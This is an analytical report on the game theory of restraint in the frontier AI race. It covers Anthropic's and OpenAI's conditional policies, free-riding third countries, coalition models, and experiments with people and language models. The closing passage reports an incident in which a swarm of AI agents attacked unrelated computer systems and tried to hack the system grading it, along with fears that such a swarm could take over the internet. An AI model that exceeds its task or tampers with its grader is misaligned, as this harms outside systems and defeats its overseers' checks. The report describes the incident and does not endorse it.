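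The policy now has two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ most for the most dangerous systems. For an AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses. It recommends that the industry as a whole have enough security to stop even well-funded attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry list alone, but it has promised to try to follow it where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

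OpenAI made its own policy conditional earlier. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and it does not appear to have withdrawn the clause.

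Anthropic therefore promises to do more if its rivals do more, and OpenAI reserves the right to do less if a rival does less. If every company adopted Anthropic's rule, they would all follow the stricter list if each was confident that the others would, but without that confidence none of them would follow it. Both outcomes would be stable, as they are between the boundaries in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The rule gives the companies no way to move from the bad outcome to the good one unless they can check on one another.

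OpenAI's clause looks more like a punishment, but it would be a weak one. The company "may" respond, so a rival cannot be sure that it will. OpenAI has also ruled out any response that would meaningfully add to the danger, which is sensible for safety but leaves a rival with little to fear. The clause concerns releases, whereas the race in the model is about development. According to Constantin, Altman wrote that such policies had concentrated on finished models and did not cover what happens during development.

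A single outside firm could also cause either company's condition to fail. OpenAI's clause applies if any frontier developer, possibly a Chinese one, releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's condition depends on which developers count as relevant and whether their claims are believable. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

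### Leading by example

Anthropic's actions since then have been bolder than its promises. Lotz reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work, and that no incident had forced it to. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future models' capabilities.

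Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". It would set Anthropic back substantially. But the closer its rivals are, the less such a delay does for safety, because it holds back the frontier only until the next firm catches up. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by two weeks and paused for six, the most capable AI in the world would stop improving for only two weeks. The delay would do much more for safety if it persuaded that rival to wait as well.

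Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how such persuasion can work. When a new employee has chosen Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He calls this a "race to the top". A company that adopts the practice gains recruits whatever its rivals do, so the process does not rely on punishment.

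This probably works best for practices that burden a company little relative to the talent they attract. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's evaluators within days, but evaluators do not by themselves delay a product. A company that slows down might lose its lead, and few recruits are worth that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that a company has most influence as an example when it is in front, and that trying to stay there pushes its rivals to race on capability as well as on safety. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

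Other critics think the voluntary steps are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, a 14-day wait after each would delay that loss by 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, but Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt one unless it is guaranteed that OpenAI and others will do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, without conditions.

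The two men are partly answering different questions. Two or three extra months would be worth a great deal to humanity even if Anthropic's rivals overtook it, but Amodei also has to consider how much influence his company would keep if it fell behind. A company that counted everyone's lives would slow down at a much lower hazard than one that counted only profits, but its restraint would still achieve nothing once a less worried rival caught up. Amodei rejects a complete stop for a similar reason, though one unrelated to OpenAI. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

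## The view that third countries decide the outcome

Amodei's worry about who builds powerful AI first applies to any developer that a deal leaves out. If every American and Chinese firm held back, developers in third countries could keep going. On this view, a US–China limit is worth keeping only until a third-country developer reaches the level at which the leaders stopped.

A country outside the deal can play three parts:

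- A free-rider enjoys the lower risk without holding back itself. While it stays well behind the frontier, it does the deal little harm.
- A defector races for the lead that the United States and China have given up.
- A host takes in firms that leave the restricted countries. It needs no AI industry of its own, only electricity, data centres and a government that will leave the newcomers alone.

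A third country could cause trouble soonest by hosting a team from OpenAI or Moonshot, which would bring its knowledge with it. A French or Korean defector would first have to catch up. No frontier developer has had a reason to relocate, because neither the American nor the Chinese government yet limits what it may train. But some countries already attract money from both sides. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes Kazakhstan as benefiting from American and Chinese investment while being in a "very precarious spot".

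Leicht's *The Moonshot* sets out the defector's reasoning. If frontier AI is indispensable and Washington is an unreliable supplier, a country that wants real sovereignty has to build its own, whatever the cost. Leicht used to dispute these premises but now thinks the evidence for them keeps growing. A US–China deal would give the defector another reason to try, because the frontier would stand still while it caught up.

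### How many countries would hold back

The standard theory of free-riding between states comes from environmental economics. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much countries can achieve through an agreement that nobody can force them to join or stay in. Such an agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

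In an example with ten equal countries, each country that holds back gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1 and loses 2.5. If *k* countries hold back, each of them gets *k* − 2.5 and each of the others gets *k*.

| Countries holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0, because the other two would stop |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
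| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9 |

A coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing to hold back, so they would stop, and the country that left would have nothing to free-ride on. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it would get 1.5 inside the coalition and gets 3 outside. If all ten countries held back, each would get 7.5, but any one of them could then leave and get 9.

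Three countries also form the minimum coalition in Schelling's sense. In any larger group, each member can leave without making the rest give up. The stable coalition brings the ten countries 22.5 in total, or 30 percent of the 75 they could have. With twenty countries, it still has three members but achieves only 15 percent of the possible total. Barrett likewise found that when many countries share a resource, agreements can do little better than no cooperation.

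Larger coalitions form when each country gives up more by holding back, but then there is less to gain from cooperating. If each country gave up 6.5 instead of 2.5, seven would hold back, but full cooperation would bring each country only 3.5.

In the repeated game, if countries believed the threat of grim trigger, a δ of only 0.17 would keep all ten in the full coalition, because a country that left would get 9 once and 0 afterwards. But the threat is hard to believe, because the other nine could get 6.5 each by carrying on without that country and would get 0 by carrying out the punishment.

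Barrett's second model therefore allows only threats that the members would not agree to call off. Suppose a cheater must hold back alone for one round while the other members race and get 1 each. In a coalition of three, the others would get only 0.5 each by forgiving the cheater, so they insist on the punishment. In a coalition of four, they would get 1.5 each, so they forgive, and the limit on coalition size is again three.

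A milder punishment could keep more countries in the agreement. Suppose all ten hold back, and after any cheating two innocent members may race for one round. Those two get 8 instead of 7.5, so they don't want to waive the punishment. The cheater gains 1.5 in the first round and loses 2 in the next, which deters it if its δ is at least 0.75. This might work for fishing or carbon emissions. For superintelligence, the round of permitted racing could itself cause the disaster.

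Other economists have also found exceptions to Barrett's pessimism. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long (2021), in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, showed that the stable coalition has an efficient size under some conditions. However, McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, point out that "self-enforcing" refers only to whether the coalition is stable, and that most such studies ignore how to make members comply once they have joined. An AI agreement would certainly face this difficulty.

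### When two countries are enough, and when one outsider is too many

Countries have very unequal shares of frontier AI development. In the earlier example, stopping all of it was worth 10 to each country, and each country that held back lost 7. The United States and China, which together do 90 percent of that development, form a stable coalition because each gets 2 while the deal lasts and neither would keep holding back alone. A third country with a 2 percent share would add only 0.2 to each country's benefit by joining, so the deal can hold without it.

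Climate research offers some support for starting with the largest players. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would help, and that emissions would still fall if those talks split into two or three competing treaties. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts with only the United States and China on its governing council. It keeps the number of parties small so that the council can respond quickly, but it also requires both countries to make sure that nobody else is advancing.

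That requirement matters because the calculation with shares assumes that stopping 90 percent of development removes 90 percent of the danger. If the danger depends only on the most capable AI, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a single outsider at the frontier reduces the benefit from 9 to 0, even if it does only 2 percent of all development. The United States and China would then each give up 7 and gain nothing.

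But such an outsider could not free-ride. If it refused to hold back, the other two would stop holding back too, and everyone would get 0. If it joined them and also gave up 7, everyone would get 3, so a country that feared the danger as much as they did would join. Only outsiders that think the danger is small, or that value the lead more than safety, could ruin the deal.

Until an outsider reaches the frontier, the deal buys time. Measure speeds so that 1 is the frontier's present pace. Then

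**time until the outsider catches up = its lag / (its speed − the speed the deal allows)**

The table applies this to an outsider that is 12 months behind.

| Outsider's speed | Leaders stop completely | Leaders continue at 0.25 | Leaders continue at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 48 months | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | Never |
| 1 | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

A developer working at half the leaders' speed falls further behind every month today, but it would catch up in two years if the leaders stopped. A full stop therefore gives a defector its best chance of catching up, while pacing the leaders' progress can keep a slow defector behind indefinitely.

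The prospect of an outsider catching up can also damage the deal beforehand. If Washington and Beijing both expected this to happen on a known date, their game would have a known last round, and each would want to start racing before the other did. Uncertainty about the date is less harmful. With the payoffs of the basic game, a government with a δ of 0.6 would keep the deal as long as the chance of an outsider ending it stayed below about 17 percent per round. At 20 percent, the government's effective δ would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, below the threshold of 0.5.

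### Third-country developers at the end of 2026

The French company Mistral is the most prominent of them. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that Mistral's Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, was the best model from outside the United States and China in independent tests in October. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, therefore ranks France third in the world.

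Mistral is a distant third behind the American and Chinese developers. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Mistral's Large 4 has 26 points on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index. In November, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra 62 points and Claude Fable 5.2 a higher score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 in October. Raschka put Kimi about three months behind the public frontier, so Mistral is probably much further behind.

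Mistral is closer to the front in cybersecurity. It reports a score of 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and then repairing a real software flaw. But Maier notes that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so the result partly measures whether a model will attempt it. France would already matter to a ban on releasing models that will do such work.

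South Korea has more developers. In August, Artificial Analysis gave Motif Technologies 47 points, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31, according to 서 (2026), *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'...업스테이지·SK텔레콤 2·3위*. These scores come from an older and easier set of tests, so they do not show that Motif is ahead of Mistral. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, 66 points.

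Of the third countries here, South Korea has the most definite plan to compete at the frontier. On 18 August, its government dropped Motif from the state-backed model project, although Motif had the highest score of the four Korean teams (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The government plans to choose two finalists in February 2027 and to start a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

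Other countries are aiming at narrower markets. Cohere, in Toronto, sells models that companies can run on their own systems. Its deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha strengthened the European push for independence from American suppliers, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Axios also calls the best South Korean and Emirati models top-tier, which seems generous to the Korean ones. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, adds Israel and Japan to the countries trying to build their own alternatives.

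Nearly all of these efforts rely on foreign technology. The table draws mainly on Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) and Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*.

| Country | Project | Foreign technology |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips; Microsoft as financier and customer |
| Japan | Noetra, a group building models for robots and industry | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips planned |
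| India | Sarvam AI's model for Indian languages, with 105 billion parameters | Amazon's cloud for government platforms |
| Indonesia | Sahabat-AI | Google's cloud, Nvidia, and Alibaba's Qwen models |

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch, but it also offers customers other developers' models. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists eleven models that Mistral serves, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai. Japan builds its own models and has also invested in an American developer. Sacra reports a Japanese investment of $41 billion for an 11 percent stake in OpenAI. That stake would lose value if a deal slowed OpenAI down.

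### Could an outsider defect?

Dependence on American chips and models gives Washington a great deal of power over would-be defectors. In June 2026, a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

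Washington could treat chips in the same way. Brookings expects that the US government might attach conditions to licences for advanced chips or restrict what foreign customers may do with rented computing power. Those customers could otherwise turn to Chinese chips, on which Meituan trained its LongCat model, so under a deal Beijing would have to refuse to sell them. The two governments could also ban trade with countries that stayed outside the deal, much as nuclear suppliers restrict what they sell.

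Money is another obstacle. Brookings cites an estimate that private investment in American AI reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, and five American companies were due to spend over $700 billion on infrastructure and equipment in 2026. The European Union's programme for up to seven large AI computing centres totals about 30 billion euros, most of which the EU still hopes to attract from private investors. Leicht finds the defector's reasoning persuasive but thinks middle powers are badly set up to act on it.

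This power is limited because the dependence is mutual. American chipmakers need lithography machines, memory and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to look for such chokepoints because they are useful in almost every future, and most useful in the dangerous ones. Clubs of chip suppliers might therefore be able to restrain outsiders, but Washington and Beijing could not run them alone.

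Open weights give third countries a way around a two-state deal. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that builds on such a model does not have to repeat the work behind it. By the catch-up formula, an outsider working at a quarter of the frontier's speed would need four years to make up a 12-month lag. If it started from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind, it would need about one year.

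Training has also become cheaper for a given level of ability. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 chips. At a hypothetical rent of $5 per chip per hour, that would come to about $29 million, not counting staff, data and earlier experiments. Mistral had just raised 3 billion euros. Models of similar ability are also getting smaller. In August, Willison (2026) noted that an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored within one point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion.

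But overtaking the leaders is harder than copying their models. The average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 was small, and Epoch AI equates it with the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The gap is wider on newer, more difficult tests. Artificial Analysis found in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34 percent of a set of scientific research tasks, against 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The one-year figure in the calculation above is therefore probably too low.

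Most open weights also come from the two countries that would sign the deal. If they stopped training better models, outsiders would have no newer ones to copy. Outsiders could also lose access to distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe a future in which American companies learn to block it and the gap grows quickly.

Stopping new releases would not affect weights that are already public, and Maier points out that anyone who has a model's weights can train away its safety restrictions. A deal on superintelligence could still work as long as today's models are not dangerous enough to matter, but a deal to keep cyberattack tools out of circulation would be too late for any model that outsiders have already downloaded.

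### What middle powers want

Most middle powers, countries with strong economies that cannot match the two leaders, seem to care more about secure access to AI than about taking the lead. ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business uses and cost a fraction of what American companies charge, and that middle powers should focus on being able to switch suppliers. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Mistral is similarly pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models.

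Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the cost of large training runs and computing centres, while each keeps control of its own applications. It considers their best opportunity to be AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where buyers care who controls the technology. Even this modest plan would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also describes growing interest in cooperation and recommends that Britain help lead it.

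The two leading powers are competing for these countries' loyalty. Twenty-four governments have signed Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, and China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. According to a draft US State Department letter that Reuters reported in August, signatories of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. If Washington insisted on this choice, some middle powers might ask whether it would also object to a group of their own.

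Third countries could agree to restraint in exchange for access to chips and models. In the ten-country example, a fourth country that joins loses 1.5, while the three existing members gain 1 each. They could transfer 1.5 to the newcomer and still be better off. But each of the original three would then do better by leaving, because the remaining members would continue without it. The United States and China would have less of this problem, since neither could leave without ending the deal. They could credibly offer chips and reliable use of their best models to countries that accepted the same limit. After the cut-off in June, though, the French or South Korean government might want more than an American promise before giving up its own programme.

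## Does adding players break cooperation in experiments?

If adding players makes restraint fail, people in laboratory experiments should cooperate less as their groups grow. Economists have tested this since the 1960s, mostly with students who play firms in a market or contribute to a shared fund. The results matter to the argument about AI companies because skeptics expect a third or fourth developer to ruin a pact, and supporters of self-restraint need at least three frontier companies to hold back together.

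### Markets with two to eight firms

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, studied groups of two to five firms that each chose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes colluded by producing less to keep the price up. Groups of three tended to produce what theory predicts for firms that do not cooperate. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at least that much.

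More time does not seem to help larger groups cooperate. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let people play for 1,200 periods and concluded that "four remain many". *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several earlier studies in which smaller groups colluded more, but in one of them the difference between two and three firms was not significant when the players were managers.

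In those studies, theory predicts some effect of group size, because the δ that a cartel needs rises with each member. Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000), in *Price competition and market concentration*, found an effect even where theory predicts none. Each bidder chose a whole number from 2 to 100, and the lowest bidder won as many points as they had bid. At any shared bid above 2, someone can gain by bidding lower, so theory predicts bids of 2 in a group of any size. Twelve students played ten rounds in groups of two, three or four, with new random groups each round. In another version, the experimenters drew pairs from 24 students.

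| Average winning bid in each of two sessions | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of two, from 12 students | 29.7 and 23.0 | 37.8 and 36.0 |
| Groups of two, from 24 students | 10.4 and 7.4 | 20.5 and 24.3 |
| Groups of three | 21.5 and 16.5 | 5.3 and 3.2 |
| Groups of four | 24.0 and 6.3 | 2.0 and 2.4 |

Rivals changed every round, so a student could rarely punish whoever had just undercut them. Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest that occasional stray bids explain the difference instead. Suppose each rival has a 5 percent chance of bidding 100 and otherwise bids 2. Against one rival, a bid of 99 earns 4.95 points on average and a bid of 2 earns about 1.05. Against two rivals, the bid of 2 is better. It earns 0.70, while the bid of 99 earns only 0.25 because it wins only if both rivals bid 100.

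Some students in larger groups tried to lead by example. In one session with groups of four, a student bid 100 in each of the first three rounds, apparently to signal willingness to cooperate. By round five, half of the twelve students were bidding 100, and in round six the average winning bid reached 28. The students then gave up, and four rounds later the average winning bid was 2.4. A company that slows down alone, hoping three rivals will follow, has a similar problem, since any one of them can spoil the attempt.

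### What talking changes

These bidders could not talk to one another. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared markets with and without chat. Groups of two, four, six or eight students, each acting as a firm, sold the same product to 300 customers, who were each willing to pay up to 100 and bought from the cheapest firm. Each group kept the same members throughout. They first played without chat, and later had one minute to exchange typed messages before each price decision.

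Each part lasted at least 20 periods, then had a five-in-six chance of continuing after each period, which gives a δ of about 0.83. The first row of the table shows the δ that theory requires for price competition.

| | 2 firms | 4 firms | 6 firms | 8 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ that sustains a cartel | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Average price without chat | 50.4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
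| Average price with chat | 93.5 | 81.3 | 65.0 | 55.2 |
| Average length of an agreement to charge 100, in periods, with chat | 10.8 | 16.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Prices were lower with more firms, with or without chat, as skeptics would expect. But the threshold for δ predicted the results badly. Firms in groups of four were patient enough to keep the price at 100 without talking, yet they averaged 6. Groups of eight should have been unable to collude at all, but when they could chat they did slightly better than pairs that couldn't. The threshold determines whether an agreement can last once everyone expects it to, and larger groups seem to have had the most trouble forming that expectation.

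Talking raised the price most for four firms, by 75 points, compared with 43 for two and 54 for eight. Pairs could already do fairly well without talking, and the largest groups struggled even when they talked. Fonseca and Normann had only six groups of each size, and the difference between two and four firms narrowly missed statistical significance. It is plausible that talking helps medium-sized groups most, but the effect is unlikely to always peak at four firms.

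The benefit also lasted after the chat ended. Six other groups of four that had the chat first averaged 89 with it and 67 after losing it. Groups of four that never had a chat averaged about 6 in the second half of the experiment, so practice alone does not explain the result. This is encouraging for the US–China dialogue, since even a channel that later closed might leave both sides with a shared understanding of what each would do.

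Larger groups repaired broken agreements much less often, although all groups could still talk. After the price fell below 99, it returned to 100 in the next period 19 percent of the time with two firms, 9 percent with four, 4 percent with six and 1 percent with eight.

Later work also used markets in which firms choose quantities. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) compared groups of two, four and six firms and again found that, when firms could not talk, groups of two colluded more easily than larger groups. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020) found that prices rose only slightly when firms could exchange hard information, which others can verify, but substantially when they could exchange soft information, such as promises. If AI developers behave similarly, inspection reports would support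 a pact better when the companies can also discuss their plans.

### Large groups that contributed as much as small ones

Public-goods experiments can separate the effect of the number of players from crowding, where each member's share shrinks as the group grows. They use the standard public-goods game, except that each player has several tokens and can contribute some and keep the rest. The individual return, *m* in the earlier formula, is the amount each player receives from one contributed token.

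Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. The larger groups cooperated less when the individual return from contributing fell as members were added, but not when it stayed the same.

Critics replied that ten people are still a small group. Isaac, Walker and Williams therefore ran 87 experiments with 1,908 people in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 (*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, 1994). Large groups were too expensive to pay in cash and too big for the laboratory, so most participants earned up to three extra points on their course grade and logged in over several weeks. Anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing, which made free-riding even easier.

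Groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10, but the advantage depended on the individual return. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, larger groups did better at a return of 0.30, but size made no significant difference at 0.75.

A possible explanation is the size of the minimum coalition, the smallest number of players who gain by all contributing. At a return of 0.30, if four players contribute one token each, each gets back 1.20 tokens, but if only three contribute, each gets back 0.90. In a group of four, contributors therefore gain only if everyone contributes, while in a group of 100, any four can gain by contributing even if the other 96 keep their tokens. At a return of 0.75, two contributors are enough, so they can gain even in a small group where some members free-ride.

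These results conflict with the market results less than they seem to, because new members split a fixed profit in a market but add to everyone's benefit in a public-goods game with a fixed individual return. Adding players probably still reduces cooperation somewhat on its own, since Martínez-Martínez and Normann found less cooperation in larger groups even at a constant threshold, but a larger shared benefit can outweigh this effect.

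The experiments therefore support the earlier distinction between commercial restraint in AI, which resembles a cartel, and restraint on catastrophic risks, which resembles a public good. But the second comparison fails if a single racer can destroy the benefit, because in the experiments four people's contributions kept their value whatever the other 96 did.

### People in a two-company AI race

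Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, came closer to the subject by having people play rival technology companies. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. In each round, both members of a pair chose between two kinds of development:

- Safe development moved the company forward one step. It earned 1 point if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.
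- Unsafe development moved it forward one and a half steps. It earned 2.4 points if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival also chose Unsafe.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company in front won 100 points, or each company won 50 if they tied. But a winner, or either company in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

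The next table shows the expected points for a race of average length (nine rounds) and what people did from the second round on.

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's points if both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each player's points if both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Points for choosing Unsafe once against a rival that never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
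| Unsafe choices by the participants | 64% | 56% | 56% |

At a maximum of 10 percent, both players do slightly better by racing together, so they have little reason to hold back. At 60 and 90 percent, racing together leaves both much worse off. But a single Unsafe round against a cautious rival turns a tie into a win at little risk, and people chose Unsafe more than half the time. The two players could see each other's every move but could not talk, and they did not find restraint easy.

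Participants were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, did not predict their behaviour. The researchers added the 10 percent version later, with a different mix of nationalities. People chose Unsafe more often in that version, but the difference was not significant in analyses that accounted for nationality and other personal characteristics.

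The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too roughly doubled, which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 67 percent. This looks like reciprocity, although the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis and warn against reading it as cause and effect.

The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. But after a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly higher odds of choosing it again.

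### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the race and extended it to as many as five companies. In the first five rounds of two-player races, the differences between models were far larger than the effect of any treatment on people. The rate of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. It ranged from 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. The human average was 56 percent, but individual people differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did.

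The results by group size for larger races cover only two small models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with group size, and each combination of model, group size and risk had only ten races.

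GPT-5.4-nano's jump from 54 percent in pairs to 84 percent in groups of three cannot be attributed to the third company alone, because the researchers did not run a matching two-player version, and adding companies also changed the prompt and the payoffs. If every company always chooses Safe, they split the prize of 100 equally. If one company chooses Unsafe once while the others stay Safe, it wins the whole prize, so it gains 50 in a race of two and 80 in a race of five. This is crowding, as in the markets, so even a clear increase would not have isolated the effect of the number of players.

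It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail with a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent.

Small changes in the prompt could also matter more than anything in the game. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models' results are therefore mainly evidence about particular models and prompts. They cannot show how people would react to a third company, and Fernández Domingos and Han tested people only in pairs.

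### From students to firms and states

The stakes in all these experiments were tiny. Fonseca and Normann's students earned about £14 on average for an hour, and human players in the AI race experiment received £2 plus a bonus of at most £5. In theory, small stakes matter less than they seem to, because multiplying every payoff by a billion leaves the threshold for δ unchanged. In practice, executives with billions at stake would take more advice and probably make fewer careless moves. The weaker result among managers suggests that professionals may not behave exactly like students. A government also has to win support at home for its choice, whereas each student decided alone.

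Unequal size probably matters more. In Fonseca and Normann's markets, any firm could serve every customer, so each of the eight was an equal threat. Most of the twenty-two AI companies on Gul's map could not take the lead next year even if all the others stopped. The relevant group for a limit at the frontier is therefore closer to four companies, the three American leaders and Moonshot, than to all twenty-two. In the experiments, groups of about four usually failed to cooperate when they could not talk but did well when they could. Neither Fonseca and Normann nor Dufwenberg and Gneezy let new firms enter, so we can learn little from their results about third-country developers that catch up later.

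Promises were also unusually easy to check in Fonseca and Normann's laboratory markets, because everyone saw every price at the end of each period. AI companies can keep a new model secret for months, so talking would probably achieve less for them than the chat did for the students. They may also face legal limits on what they can discuss, since the students' talks about prices would be illegal for real firms in most countries.

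The largest difference is that a failed group could always try again. In the markets and public-goods games, a lapse cost some money, and play continued. In the AI race experiment, a setback hurt only a company that had won or tied, and it came after the race was over. None of these experiments let one player cause a disaster for everyone. If the first broken agreement had ended the game, Fonseca and Normann's groups of eight would have kept the full price for fewer than four periods on average, even when they could chat.

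Fear of such a disaster might make real players more careful than the students were. In the AI race experiment with human players, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent had almost no effect. But those players could lose only a few pounds, and they could not harm anyone else.

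## Can governments hold their own AI firms to a limit?

The months around 12 September 2026 provide the best evidence so far on whether a government is able and willing to hold its own AI firms to a limit. On that day, the heads of four American AI companies began talking in public about slowing down. In Fonseca and Normann's laboratory markets, groups of four firms rarely cooperated until the experimenters let them talk. But within a week, some of the AI companies' customers had sued them for talking about a slowdown, and President Donald Trump had rejected calls for regulation.

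### From the July letter to the White House accord

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. Because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

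By September, Amodei was calling for companies to begin slowing "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His essay gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

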